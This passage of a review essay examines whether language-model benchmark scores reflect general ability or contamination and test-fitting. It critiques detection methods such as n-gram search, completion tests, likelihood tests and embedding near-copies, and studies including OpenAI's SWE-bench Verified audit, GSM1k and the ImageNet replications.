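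There is evidence that language models are not literal lookup tables. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes a prompt that gives "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20" and then asks for 8 + 3. A language model will answer 12, having picked up from the two examples that it should add one to each sum. A table of stored sums would give 11. The lookup-table theory can explain 12 only if ordinary addition counts as similar enough to addition with an extra step.

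Some of Cunningham's own work also weighs against the simplest version of the theory. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) argues that models trained mainly on human judgements rarely go beyond what experts know, but that models trained against a source of truth, such as an automatic check, can extend human knowledge. An answer that nobody knew beforehand cannot have been in the training text. But he also suggests that a vast number of problems may reduce to a few dozen standard ones, so a reasonably smart model could recognise which one it faces and apply the textbook method. He concludes that evaluators need either problems too strange to match to a textbook or standard problems on which the model must improve on the best known method.

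### Calling every success familiar

The test-fitting account becomes untestable if its supporters decide what counts as familiar after seeing the result. Jeremy Howard, who teaches a well-known online course on machine learning, came close to this in a March 2026 podcast interview quoted in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. He said that models can't really extrapolate outside their training distribution, the range of material they learned from. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude wrote a C compiler in the programming language Rust without access to any compiler's source code. Howard counted this as interpolation because the training data already contained compilers and Rust programs. He had heard from mathematicians that AI solutions to Erdős problems, questions left open by Paul Erdős, were also combinations of closely related known ideas.

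As evidence of copying, Howard pointed out that Claude's compiler repeats an unusual design choice that Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler software LLVM, now regards as a mistake. If no other compiler makes the same choice, copying is a good explanation. Finding the same design in another compiler could refute that explanation.

Howard's general claim is much harder to refute. He acknowledged that the training data are so vast, and can be combined in so many ways, that nobody yet knows the limits of interpolation. A reader replied that if the distribution includes everything anyone has written and every abstract recombination of it, it is unclear what lies outside. The reader added that saying a model failed because it left the distribution explains nothing unless someone can predict such failures in advance.

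The lookup-table theory has the same problem. If a model plays chmess badly, a defender can say that chmess is too unlike chess, and if it plays well, that chmess breaks down into chess and one simple instruction, both of which are common. *Against LLM Reductionism* similarly argues that people mean different things when they call a model "just" a lookup table. It recommends dropping the phrase and saying exactly what the model cannot do.

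A circular definition need not make a whole theory untestable. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents that improve algorithms to robots that can reach only the lower apples on a tree. They define a low-hanging apple as one that an agent can pick, so no single success can show that an agent reached a high one. But their model also predicts how progress will slow down. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, r its speed and x the amount spent on it, then without any human work

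share of apples remaining = λe^(−rx) + (1 − λ)

When λ is 0.6 and rx is 1, 62% of the apples remain. Doubling the spending leaves 48%, doubling it again leaves 41%, and no amount of spending brings the share below 40%. An agent that kept making large gains without a better model or better supporting software would count against this prediction.

The test-fitting account needs a similar commitment, ideally a measure of how similar test items are to training items, chosen before the test. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) shows what such a measure might involve. It compares a small model's successes with its training data to see whether they are better explained by many moderately similar training items or by a few very similar ones. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for commercial models because, as *Large Language Models and Emergence*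 (2025) points out, they typically don't know the training data.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that common experiments let a model generalise in several ways at once, so it is hard to say how much pattern matching achieves by itself.

### Blaming every failure on the prompt

Supporters of the general-ability account can make the opposite mistake and blame every failure on poor instructions. The reader who criticised Howard finds that models mostly fail because they lack context, and treats Claude as smarter than the reader in every way "provided that Claude knows all the relevant information I know", but adds that Claude never really does. Since nobody can meet that condition, no failure can count against the claim.

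Poor prompting is sometimes the right explanation, however. Early versions of ChatGPT were notorious for making illegal chess moves. According to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the model could play at a rating of around 1000, roughly the level of a casual player, with the right prompt. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes a later investigation by the blogger Dynomight, who suspected that presenting a game as a chat made models play much worse. Willison reports that, after extensive work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as an older model that simply continued the text. This improvement is direct evidence that the original prompt was part of the problem.

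A test can also be unfair in ways that a better prompt would not fix. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* discusses puzzles about stacking coloured blocks, which researchers disguised to stop models from relying on familiar examples. In one version an object could "feast" another, and another version used random strings of letters. The post objects that the first wording goes against normal English and that people would find the second nearly incomprehensible. A better disguise would use new but natural wording, and the researchers could check that people can still solve the puzzles.

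An evaluator can limit both excuses by setting the conditions before the test. The general-ability side could write its preferred prompt using practice problems, without seeing the test, and accept the resulting score. The test-fitting side could list the tasks it considers unfamiliar and accept success on any of them as evidence against its account.

### How much one result should count

Predictions are easier to judge if they include probabilities. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gave a 75% chance that models would keep improving at block puzzles and at ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, as they grew. Its forecast for models with additional software allowed at most 10,000 calls to the model per problem, because the result might depend on how much computing people were willing to use. It also gave a 65% chance that the current approach would lead to original AI research,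 but admitted that nobody could really settle that forecast. Its author later treated OpenAI's o1-preview's much better results on block puzzles, including the disguised version, as significant evidence for general reasoning.

A made-up example shows how to calculate the strength of a result. An evaluator replaces an old test with a fresh one of the same kind. The general-ability account predicts a 1-point fall in the model's score, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of results should lie within 2 points of the prediction. The version of the test-fitting account based on memorised items predicts a 10-point fall, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The score falls by 3 points.

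If both predictions follow a normal distribution, the probability density of a result x is

density = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

where μ is the predicted fall and σ is the standard deviation. With x = 3, the calculation is:

- General ability: 0.1995 × exp(−(3 − 1)² / 8) = 0.1995 × 0.6065 = 0.1210
- Test-fitting: 0.0997 × exp(−(3 − 10)² / 32) = 0.0997 × 0.2163 = 0.0216
- Likelihood ratio: 0.1210 / 0.0216 ≈ 5.6

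The evidence therefore favours general ability by about 5.6 to 1. Multiplying someone's earlier odds in favour of general ability by this ratio gives their updated odds. Someone who thought the two predictions equally likely should now give general ability about an 85% chance. Someone who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of test-fitting should now give general ability about 58%.

The ratio changes if the predictions become vaguer:

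| Standard deviation, general ability | Standard deviation, test-fitting | Ratio in favour of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 40 | 12.3 |

Doubling the test-fitting account's standard deviation helps it, because a small fall is then less surprising. If both predictions are very vague, the result barely helps us choose between the accounts. But if only one is extremely vague, that account suffers. With a standard deviation of 40, the test-fitting prediction covers everything from a collapse to a large improvement, so it gives little probability to a fall of about 3 points. Supporters avoid this problem if they never state a distribution and just call the result compatible with their view.

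A prediction can also be too precise. If each test has 1,000 questions and the model's accuracy is about 80%, the random choice of questions alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.8 points in the difference between the scores. With 200 questions in each test, that standard deviation is 4 points, so a prediction with a standard deviation of 2 would be overconfident.

The ratio compares only the two predictions that went into it. If the developer trained the model on that kind of question without using any test items, the test-fitting account might also predict a fall of 1 point with a standard deviation of 2. The ratio would then be 1 to 1 whatever the score on the fresh test, and the evaluator would need a kind of task the model was not trained on to tell the accounts apart.

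## Tracing answers back to the training data

The most direct way to find out whether a model has seen a test item is to search its training data for the item. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial models, so researchers have also developed methods that need only the model's replies or the probabilities it assigns to a text. Every method misses some contamination and can raise false alarms.

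### Searching for shared word sequences

The simplest search is for long runs of words that a test item shares with a training document. Researchers call a run of n consecutive words an n-gram. OpenAI looked for shared 13-grams when it trained GPT-3, and for shared strings of 50 characters when it trained GPT-4.

Either filter would catch a web page that reproduces GSM8K's problem about Natalia's clips but would miss the reworded version about a baker's loaves, which shares no long run of words with the original. Both filters miss translations for the same reason. They also raise false alarms on text that many documents share. A history question that quotes a famous speech will overlap with every page that quotes the speech, including pages that don't help answer the question. Looking for shorter runs catches more copies but raises more false alarms.

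This kind of search can be very effective when developers publish their data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of OLMo3, one of the open model families that Wen and colleagues studied. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. OLMo3's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error.

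When the training data are secret, researchers can search the web instead, assuming that developers probably collected what is easy to find there. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They took 513 questions, nine from each subject, and searched for the first 150 characters of each. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word runs and the correct answer. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, and the rate was highest (18.1%) in science, technology and mathematics.

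The search engine may return pages that were never in a training set and miss pages that were. The rule about answers is also weak when the answer is short, because a number such as 4 appears on almost any page. The figures for single subjects mean little because they can be based on very few questions. The highest rate, 66.7% for philosophy, is six questions out of nine.

Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they did not measure this. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed factor of 0.4:

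0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.041

The formula gives a gain for any model with that accuracy, even one that has never seen the questions.

### Asking a model to complete a test item

If a model can supply a missing part of a test item that nobody could work out from the rest, the item was probably in its training data. This check, called a completion test, requires only the model's replies, so outsiders can try it on commercial systems. Researchers have used completion tests to find contaminated mathematics problems in studies of reinforcement learning.

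Reddy and Karmakar tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on their 513 questions in two ways. In the first, they hid a wrong option and asked the model for the option's original wording. On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly and at least half the words of 45.8%. In the second, they hid the longest significant word in the question, and the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. The researchers counted a question as memorised if a model either supplied the hidden word or matched half of the hidden option. By that measure, the models had memorised an average of 72.5% of the questions.

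That figure is very probably too high. The comparison for the hidden word was the chance of drawing it at random from the vocabulary, about 0.002%, but pretraining teaches models to predict words from their context. A person who had never seen MMLU could fill in "photosynthesis" in a question about how plants turn sunlight into sugar. Options can be guessable too. Some MMLU questions offer the four combinations of true and false for two statements, so anyone who sees three of them can supply the fourth. A better comparison would use new questions in the same style:

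evidence of memory = success on published items − success on new items

If models could fill in 40% of the hidden words in new questions, only about 7 points of the 47.4% would be evidence of memory. The exact wording of a wrong option is harder to guess, so the 14.2% is more convincing, though it also needs to be compared with the rate on new questions.

DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly, yet it matched at least half of the hidden option 76.6% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to a separate form of memorisation, in which the model stores the gist of a question without its wording. A fault in how they processed its replies seems more likely. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and such a reply could contain half the words of almost any option without matching it exactly. In another of their experiments, the model also scored 29.2%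 on the original questions, barely better than guessing, although DeepSeek had reported about 91% on the full benchmark.

The other experiment tested whether accuracy depended on familiar wording. GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions from six subjects, once in different words and once with indirect descriptions in place of key names. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. But the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the originals, which would make the fall on the indirect questions 11.5 points instead of 7. Each subject supplied about the same number of questions, so the two averages should nearly agree, and at least one is probably wrong. Even a model that had memorised nothing might lose points on the indirect questions, because it first has to work out what the descriptions refer to.

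Reddy and Karmakar argue that their experiments support each other because accuracy fell most in law and ethics (19.8 points each), where they say contamination was high. But the results match only loosely. Their ethics questions came from the Moral Scenarios subject, while the high contamination rates were in Philosophy and Moral Disputes. The humanities as a whole had the lowest contamination rate of any category.

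### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) provides a stronger case. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a real bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers check 1,699 problems from an earlier one and remove those that were faulty.

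The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests called a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned.
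- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One bug report described a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These problems were the hardest for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500.

The faults also helped to expose contamination, because a model cannot deduce an arbitrary name from a bug report that leaves it out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. That is 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the leading score had gained in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project being tested, might have added it around version 4.1. The model could have learned that from Django's release notes without seeing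 the benchmark, and a search for copies of the benchmark would not find this kind of leak.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the problem, the published fix and the tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. One judge model graded how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced details of some published fixes. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only a problem's ID, produced the description, the corrected code and the line numbers.

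An interrogator that has the answer can hint at it, and some of the examples are weaker evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. Many programmers would guess the main part of the fix from that, though perhaps not the extra check for a missing password. Gemini's reply is much harder to explain without contamination.

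The audit shows that each model had seen some of the problems, but it gives no overall rate. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on problems they saw in training, but gives no figures. It concludes that progress on the benchmark no longer reflects meaningful progress in real software development. The published evidence is enough reason not to trust small differences between leading models, but it does not show how much of an 80% score comes from contamination. The same test on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

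### Testing probabilities and the order of items

A model may have seen a text in training without being able to recite it. Likelihood tests look for a weaker sign of exposure, which is that the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. These tests require the probability of each token, which many commercial services do not provide.

Min-K%, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), looks only at the least probable tokens. If E is the set containing the k% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, then

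score = average of log P(token | earlier tokens) over the tokens in E

The idea is that new text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability, while text from the training data contains fewer. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and k is 20, so the score depends on the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is about −1.96. If they are 0.001 and 0.01, it is about −5.76. The evaluator chooses a threshold and treats any text with a higher score as training data.

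Predictable writing causes false positives, because a model can predict much of a standard legal notice even if it was never trained on it. The test also misses training texts that had too little effect on the model, such as an unusual passage that appeared only once. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that likelihood tests did barely better than guessing in most settings when training and non-training texts came from the same sources. They think some earlier tests succeeded because the two sets of texts came from different periods. If all the non-training texts describe recent events, a test can separate them from older training texts without detecting memorisation.

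Another test avoids having to decide how probable a text should be. The items in many benchmarks have no natural order, so a model that has never seen the benchmark file should have no preference for the published sequence over a shuffled one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the probability of the published sequence with the probabilities of many random ones. In the simplest version,

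p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffled orders)

If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffled orders, p is 0.01, meaning that an uncontaminated model would produce this result only one time in a hundred.

This known rate of false alarms is a major advantage, but it holds only if the published order really is arbitrary. If the items run from easy to hard, or are grouped by topic, a model that never saw the benchmark may still assign that order a higher probability because it makes more sense. The test also misses contamination if the developer shuffled the items before training, or if single questions reached the data from scattered web pages. Oren and colleagues planted test sets in the training data of a small model and detected them reliably when there were at least ten copies, but less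 reliably with fewer. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in the public models they checked, though those models may have seen the questions in some other form.

### Searching for near-copies by meaning

To find items that say the same thing in other words, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model. This is a program that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

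cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a near-copy of a test item only if learning to solve the first would be enough to solve the second, so similar subject matter alone does not qualify. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data included a function that did the same job with different code. The researchers used similarity to pick candidate pairs, had a language model judge each pair, and had a stronger model check the pairs it accepted.

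They searched all of OLMo3's fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. In each dataset, at least one of the 100 closest matches was a near-copy for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a set of harder competitive programming tasks. Word-overlap filters would have caught very few of these. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces near-copies and 0.27% of the MBPP ones, and all the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.57%. But OLMo3's developers had already filtered their data in a similar way, so the remaining near-copies were likely to be ones that such filters miss.

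Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covered only part of the other. It also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. They describe their totals as lower bounds because the judge missed some matches and they searched only part of the data.

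False alarms, however, raise the totals, because one accepted match out of 100 is enough for a problem to count as having a near-copy. If a judge wrongly accepts 5.5% of unrelated pairs and its errors are independent, a problem with no near-copies has a 99.7% chance of appearing to have one (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). If the second check reduces the error rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to 9.5%. The CodeForces total therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the second check. When the researchers counted only the single closest match, which makes this kind of error much less likely, 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a near-copy. The MBPP result is also more reliable, because about 40% of the matches sampled for that benchmark were near-copies.

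### How near-copies affect scores

Spiesberger and colleagues next measured how such items affect scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned OLMo3 on copies or near-copies of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a different benchmark meant to require similar skills. The MuSR questions they used are murder mysteries in which the model must choose between two suspects. In the table, the near-copies of MuSR are the most heavily altered ones, and those of ZebraLogic are reworded puzzles.

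| Benchmark | Trained on | Score before | Copied half after | Other half after | Control before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Near-copies | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Near-copies | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
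| MBPP | Near-copies | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Training on near-copies of half the MuSR mysteries raised the score by more than 20 points, and by as much on the other half, so the model must have learned something about this kind of mystery in general. Training on items on similar subjects that were not near-copies had almost no effect on MuSR. The effect of near-copies varied a lot between benchmarks. Near-copies of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered set lowered the score by more than 8 points.

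The researchers call a gain shallow when it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. On the mysteries used as the control for MuSR, OLMo3 scored close to the 24% it would get by guessing, so they may have been too hard to reveal a modest improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. MBPP had a more suitable control, and training on near-copies raised the control score by 11.7 points, which is some evidence that such training can improve a wider skill.

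Spiesberger and colleagues also ran an experiment with a more realistic proportion of near-copies. From their MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are near-copies of any given test item. They replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with near-copies of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than they did after training on clean data. OLMo3's result was less clear than the others, because there was no difference after five passes and part of the later gap came from the cleanly trained version getting worse.

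The amount of training data is realistic for each item but perhaps not for the benchmark as a whole, since 5% of all the examples came from one narrow kind of puzzle. This is close to deliberately training on the test task. The practice may be common among commercial developers, who generate large numbers of artificial examples, but data from OLMo3 can't confirm this.

### Whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful

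In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so similarly, near the highest level yet reached, that its scores no longer distinguish them. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. If leaked items were the main reason benchmarks saturate, private ones should last longer.

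Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a test with n items,

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

A benchmark with 10,000 items and scores of 90% and 88% has a standard error of 0.044 and a saturation index of 0.82, which counts as high. Akhtar and colleagues calculate this error by dividing the variance by √n, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the analysis. The usual formula divides by n, which would give a standard error of 0.0044 and an index of almost zero. They report that using n leaves the ranking of benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92) but keeps only 18.3% of them in the same category. Their finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated therefore depends on the choice of √n.

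Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy. If secrecy cut the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still become saturated about 26% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues found no support for the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, though they treat their result as a rejection of it.

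Saturation is also different from contamination. A benchmark with no leaked items will saturate if every leading model masters the task. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated, if one developer's model was trained on the items and pulls ahead of the rest. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether leaked items inflate scores, but it suggests that hiding the items may not prevent saturation for long, perhaps because developers can still train on the same kind of question. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

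### Estimating each document's influence

Finding a test item in the training data does not show that the model used it. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular training document had counted slightly more or slightly less. For a document z and an answer a,

influence = ∇log P(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

The term ∇log P(z) is the direction in which changing the weights most increases the probability of the document, and ∇log P(a) is the equivalent for the answer. H describes how sharply the training error rises as the weights move in each direction. A positive result means learning the document made the answer more probable.

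A model with a single weight shows how the estimate works. Training on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 sets the weight to their average, 5. The influence function estimates that removing the 9 would lower the weight by (9 − 5)/3, or about 1.33. Retraining without the 9 would actually lower it by 2, to 3. The estimate is poor because one example out of three has a large effect. With 1,000 examples and the same average, removing the 9 would lower the weight by 4/999, and the estimate of 4/1,000 would be almost exact.

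The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true of a language model.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For more than half of the factual questions, the answer appeared in the documents that most influenced the smaller model. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents,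 even when they were elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one calculation of a line's slope tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of the influential documents contained formulas or code for the method.

These results are evidence against the idea that the models were reciting stored answers to the mathematical questions. They fit Cunningham's lookup-table theory better, since a model that learns a method from worked examples still depends on having seen similar tasks. However, the 5 million documents were a small fraction of the pretraining data, so the sample could have missed a document containing the exact answer. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the researchers examined only pretraining.

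In an earlier study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined models with up to 52 billion weights. In the smaller models, the most influential documents often shared words with the answer. In the larger ones, they were more often related to it by theme, and were sometimes in another language. This generalisation had clear limits, however, because a document usually lost its influence if the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases.

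A document can influence a model's answer without containing it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining*, Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) searched all of the more than 160 billion tokens used to pretrain a model with 8 billion weights. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their method of estimating influence was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew.

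### What contamination proves about ability

Contamination makes a score unreliable, but it does not prove that the model lacks the ability. A student who saw the exam paper in advance might have passed without it. If an evaluator knows exactly which items leaked, the possible damage has a limit:

score without contamination ≥ reported score − share of items contaminated

A model that scores 80% on a test with 13.8% of its items contaminated would have scored at least 66.2% without the leak. That minimum assumes the worst case, in which the model answered every contaminated item correctly and only because of the leak. It holds only if the search found all the contamination and practice on the leaked items did not help with the others. Spiesberger and colleagues found that both conditions can fail. Since every MBPP problem had a near-copy, the calculation gives no useful minimum for that benchmark.

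Comparing a model's accuracy on contaminated and clean items can also be misleading. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-copies in OLMo3's data, so a model would probably do better on the contaminated problems even if it had learned nothing from the copies.

OLMo3's ZebraLogic score shows how contamination and real improvement can occur together. In the training stage before reinforcement learning, the score rose from 18% to 28.4%. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies or near-copies of the test puzzles in that stage's data, and they attribute the gain to better logical reasoning in general. The score then rose to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, whose data contained about half of the test. They think this smaller gain probably came from training on the test puzzles.

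## Writing fresh tests and altering old ones

Evaluators who can't search a model's training data can write new questions the model has never seen. If a high score came from remembered questions, it should fall on the new ones. But scores also fall when the new questions are harder, so a fresh test has to match the old one closely. It takes less work to alter the old questions, for example by changing their numbers or rules.

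### Matching the old test

New items should come from the same kind of source as the old ones, be equally difficult and be marked in the same way. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers did this for GSM8K. Their fresh test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems. Annotators at Scale AI read three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps, then wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team dropped it if the answers differed. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The remaining problems still tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, which can make arithmetic harder for models, so the researchers discarded another 170 to make the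 two sets more alike.

They then used human annotators to check how closely the new problems matched GSM8K. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the fresh test may be slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also did about equally well on both tests. This last check is weak, because models that can solve very few problems of either kind would get similar scores even if one test were harder.

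A new benchmark may differ in difficulty from an older one on the same subject. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that leading models scored around 23% on that benchmark, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures are old. The SWE-bench Pro tasks were also meant to be harder, so the difference does not show how much of the higher score came from fitting to the test.

Faulty items can also change scores substantially. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares the editions of Terminal-Bench from before and after repairs. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. The average pass rate across all the agents rose from 5% to 80% on one repaired task. On another it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the checker had been accepting wrong answers when a broken file left it with no correct answer to compare them against. A fresh test with more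 faults than the old one will make every model look fitted to the old test. If 5% of the new items are impossible to pass, a model that would otherwise score 90% will score 85.5%.

### New photographs for old image tests

The best-known attempt to repeat a benchmark comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

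They split a fall of this kind into three parts:

old score − new score = excess from tuning to the old items + effect of harder new items + chance in the new sample

Chance could not explain the falls, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images it should move a score by only about 1 point. Tuning to the old items was the obvious suspect, since researchers had used those images to choose between models for years. If it were responsible, the later models should have lost the most, having had more opportunity to benefit. In fact they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the relationship between the scores was roughly

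new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so a model with 90% on the old test would get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 98% would get about 93%. The ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model slipped to third.

That left the difficulty of the images. Recht and colleagues had asked crowd workers whether each candidate image showed the intended object, and they used the share who said yes to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. They removed incorrect images from all three.

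| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who said yes | Change from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% said yes | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor decision about which correct images to include therefore changed scores by about 14 points. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

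The matched version was also harder than its makers realised. About ten workers judged each image, so the measured share who accepted it was imprecise. Suppose 80% of the candidates have a true share of 50% and the rest have a true share of 80%. Of the images that 7 out of 10 workers accept, about 70% will have a true share of only 50%, and the average true share will be 59%. An evaluator who matches these images to old ones with a true share of 70% will get a harder test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall unexplained.

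### How much reuse can inflate a score

There is a limit to how much luck can inflate the best of several scores on the same test. A score on n items has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), and the highest of k such scores exceeds its true value, on average, by at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives

expected excess ≤ √(ln k / (2n))

For 100 models and 1,000 items, this is √(4.605/2,000), or 4.8 points. The limit grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks faster with the number of items:

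| Models tried | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 6.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 8.3 points | 2.6 points |

The actual excess is usually smaller. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated mistakes, the best score on 1,000 items will be about 3.2 points too high. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the excess further.

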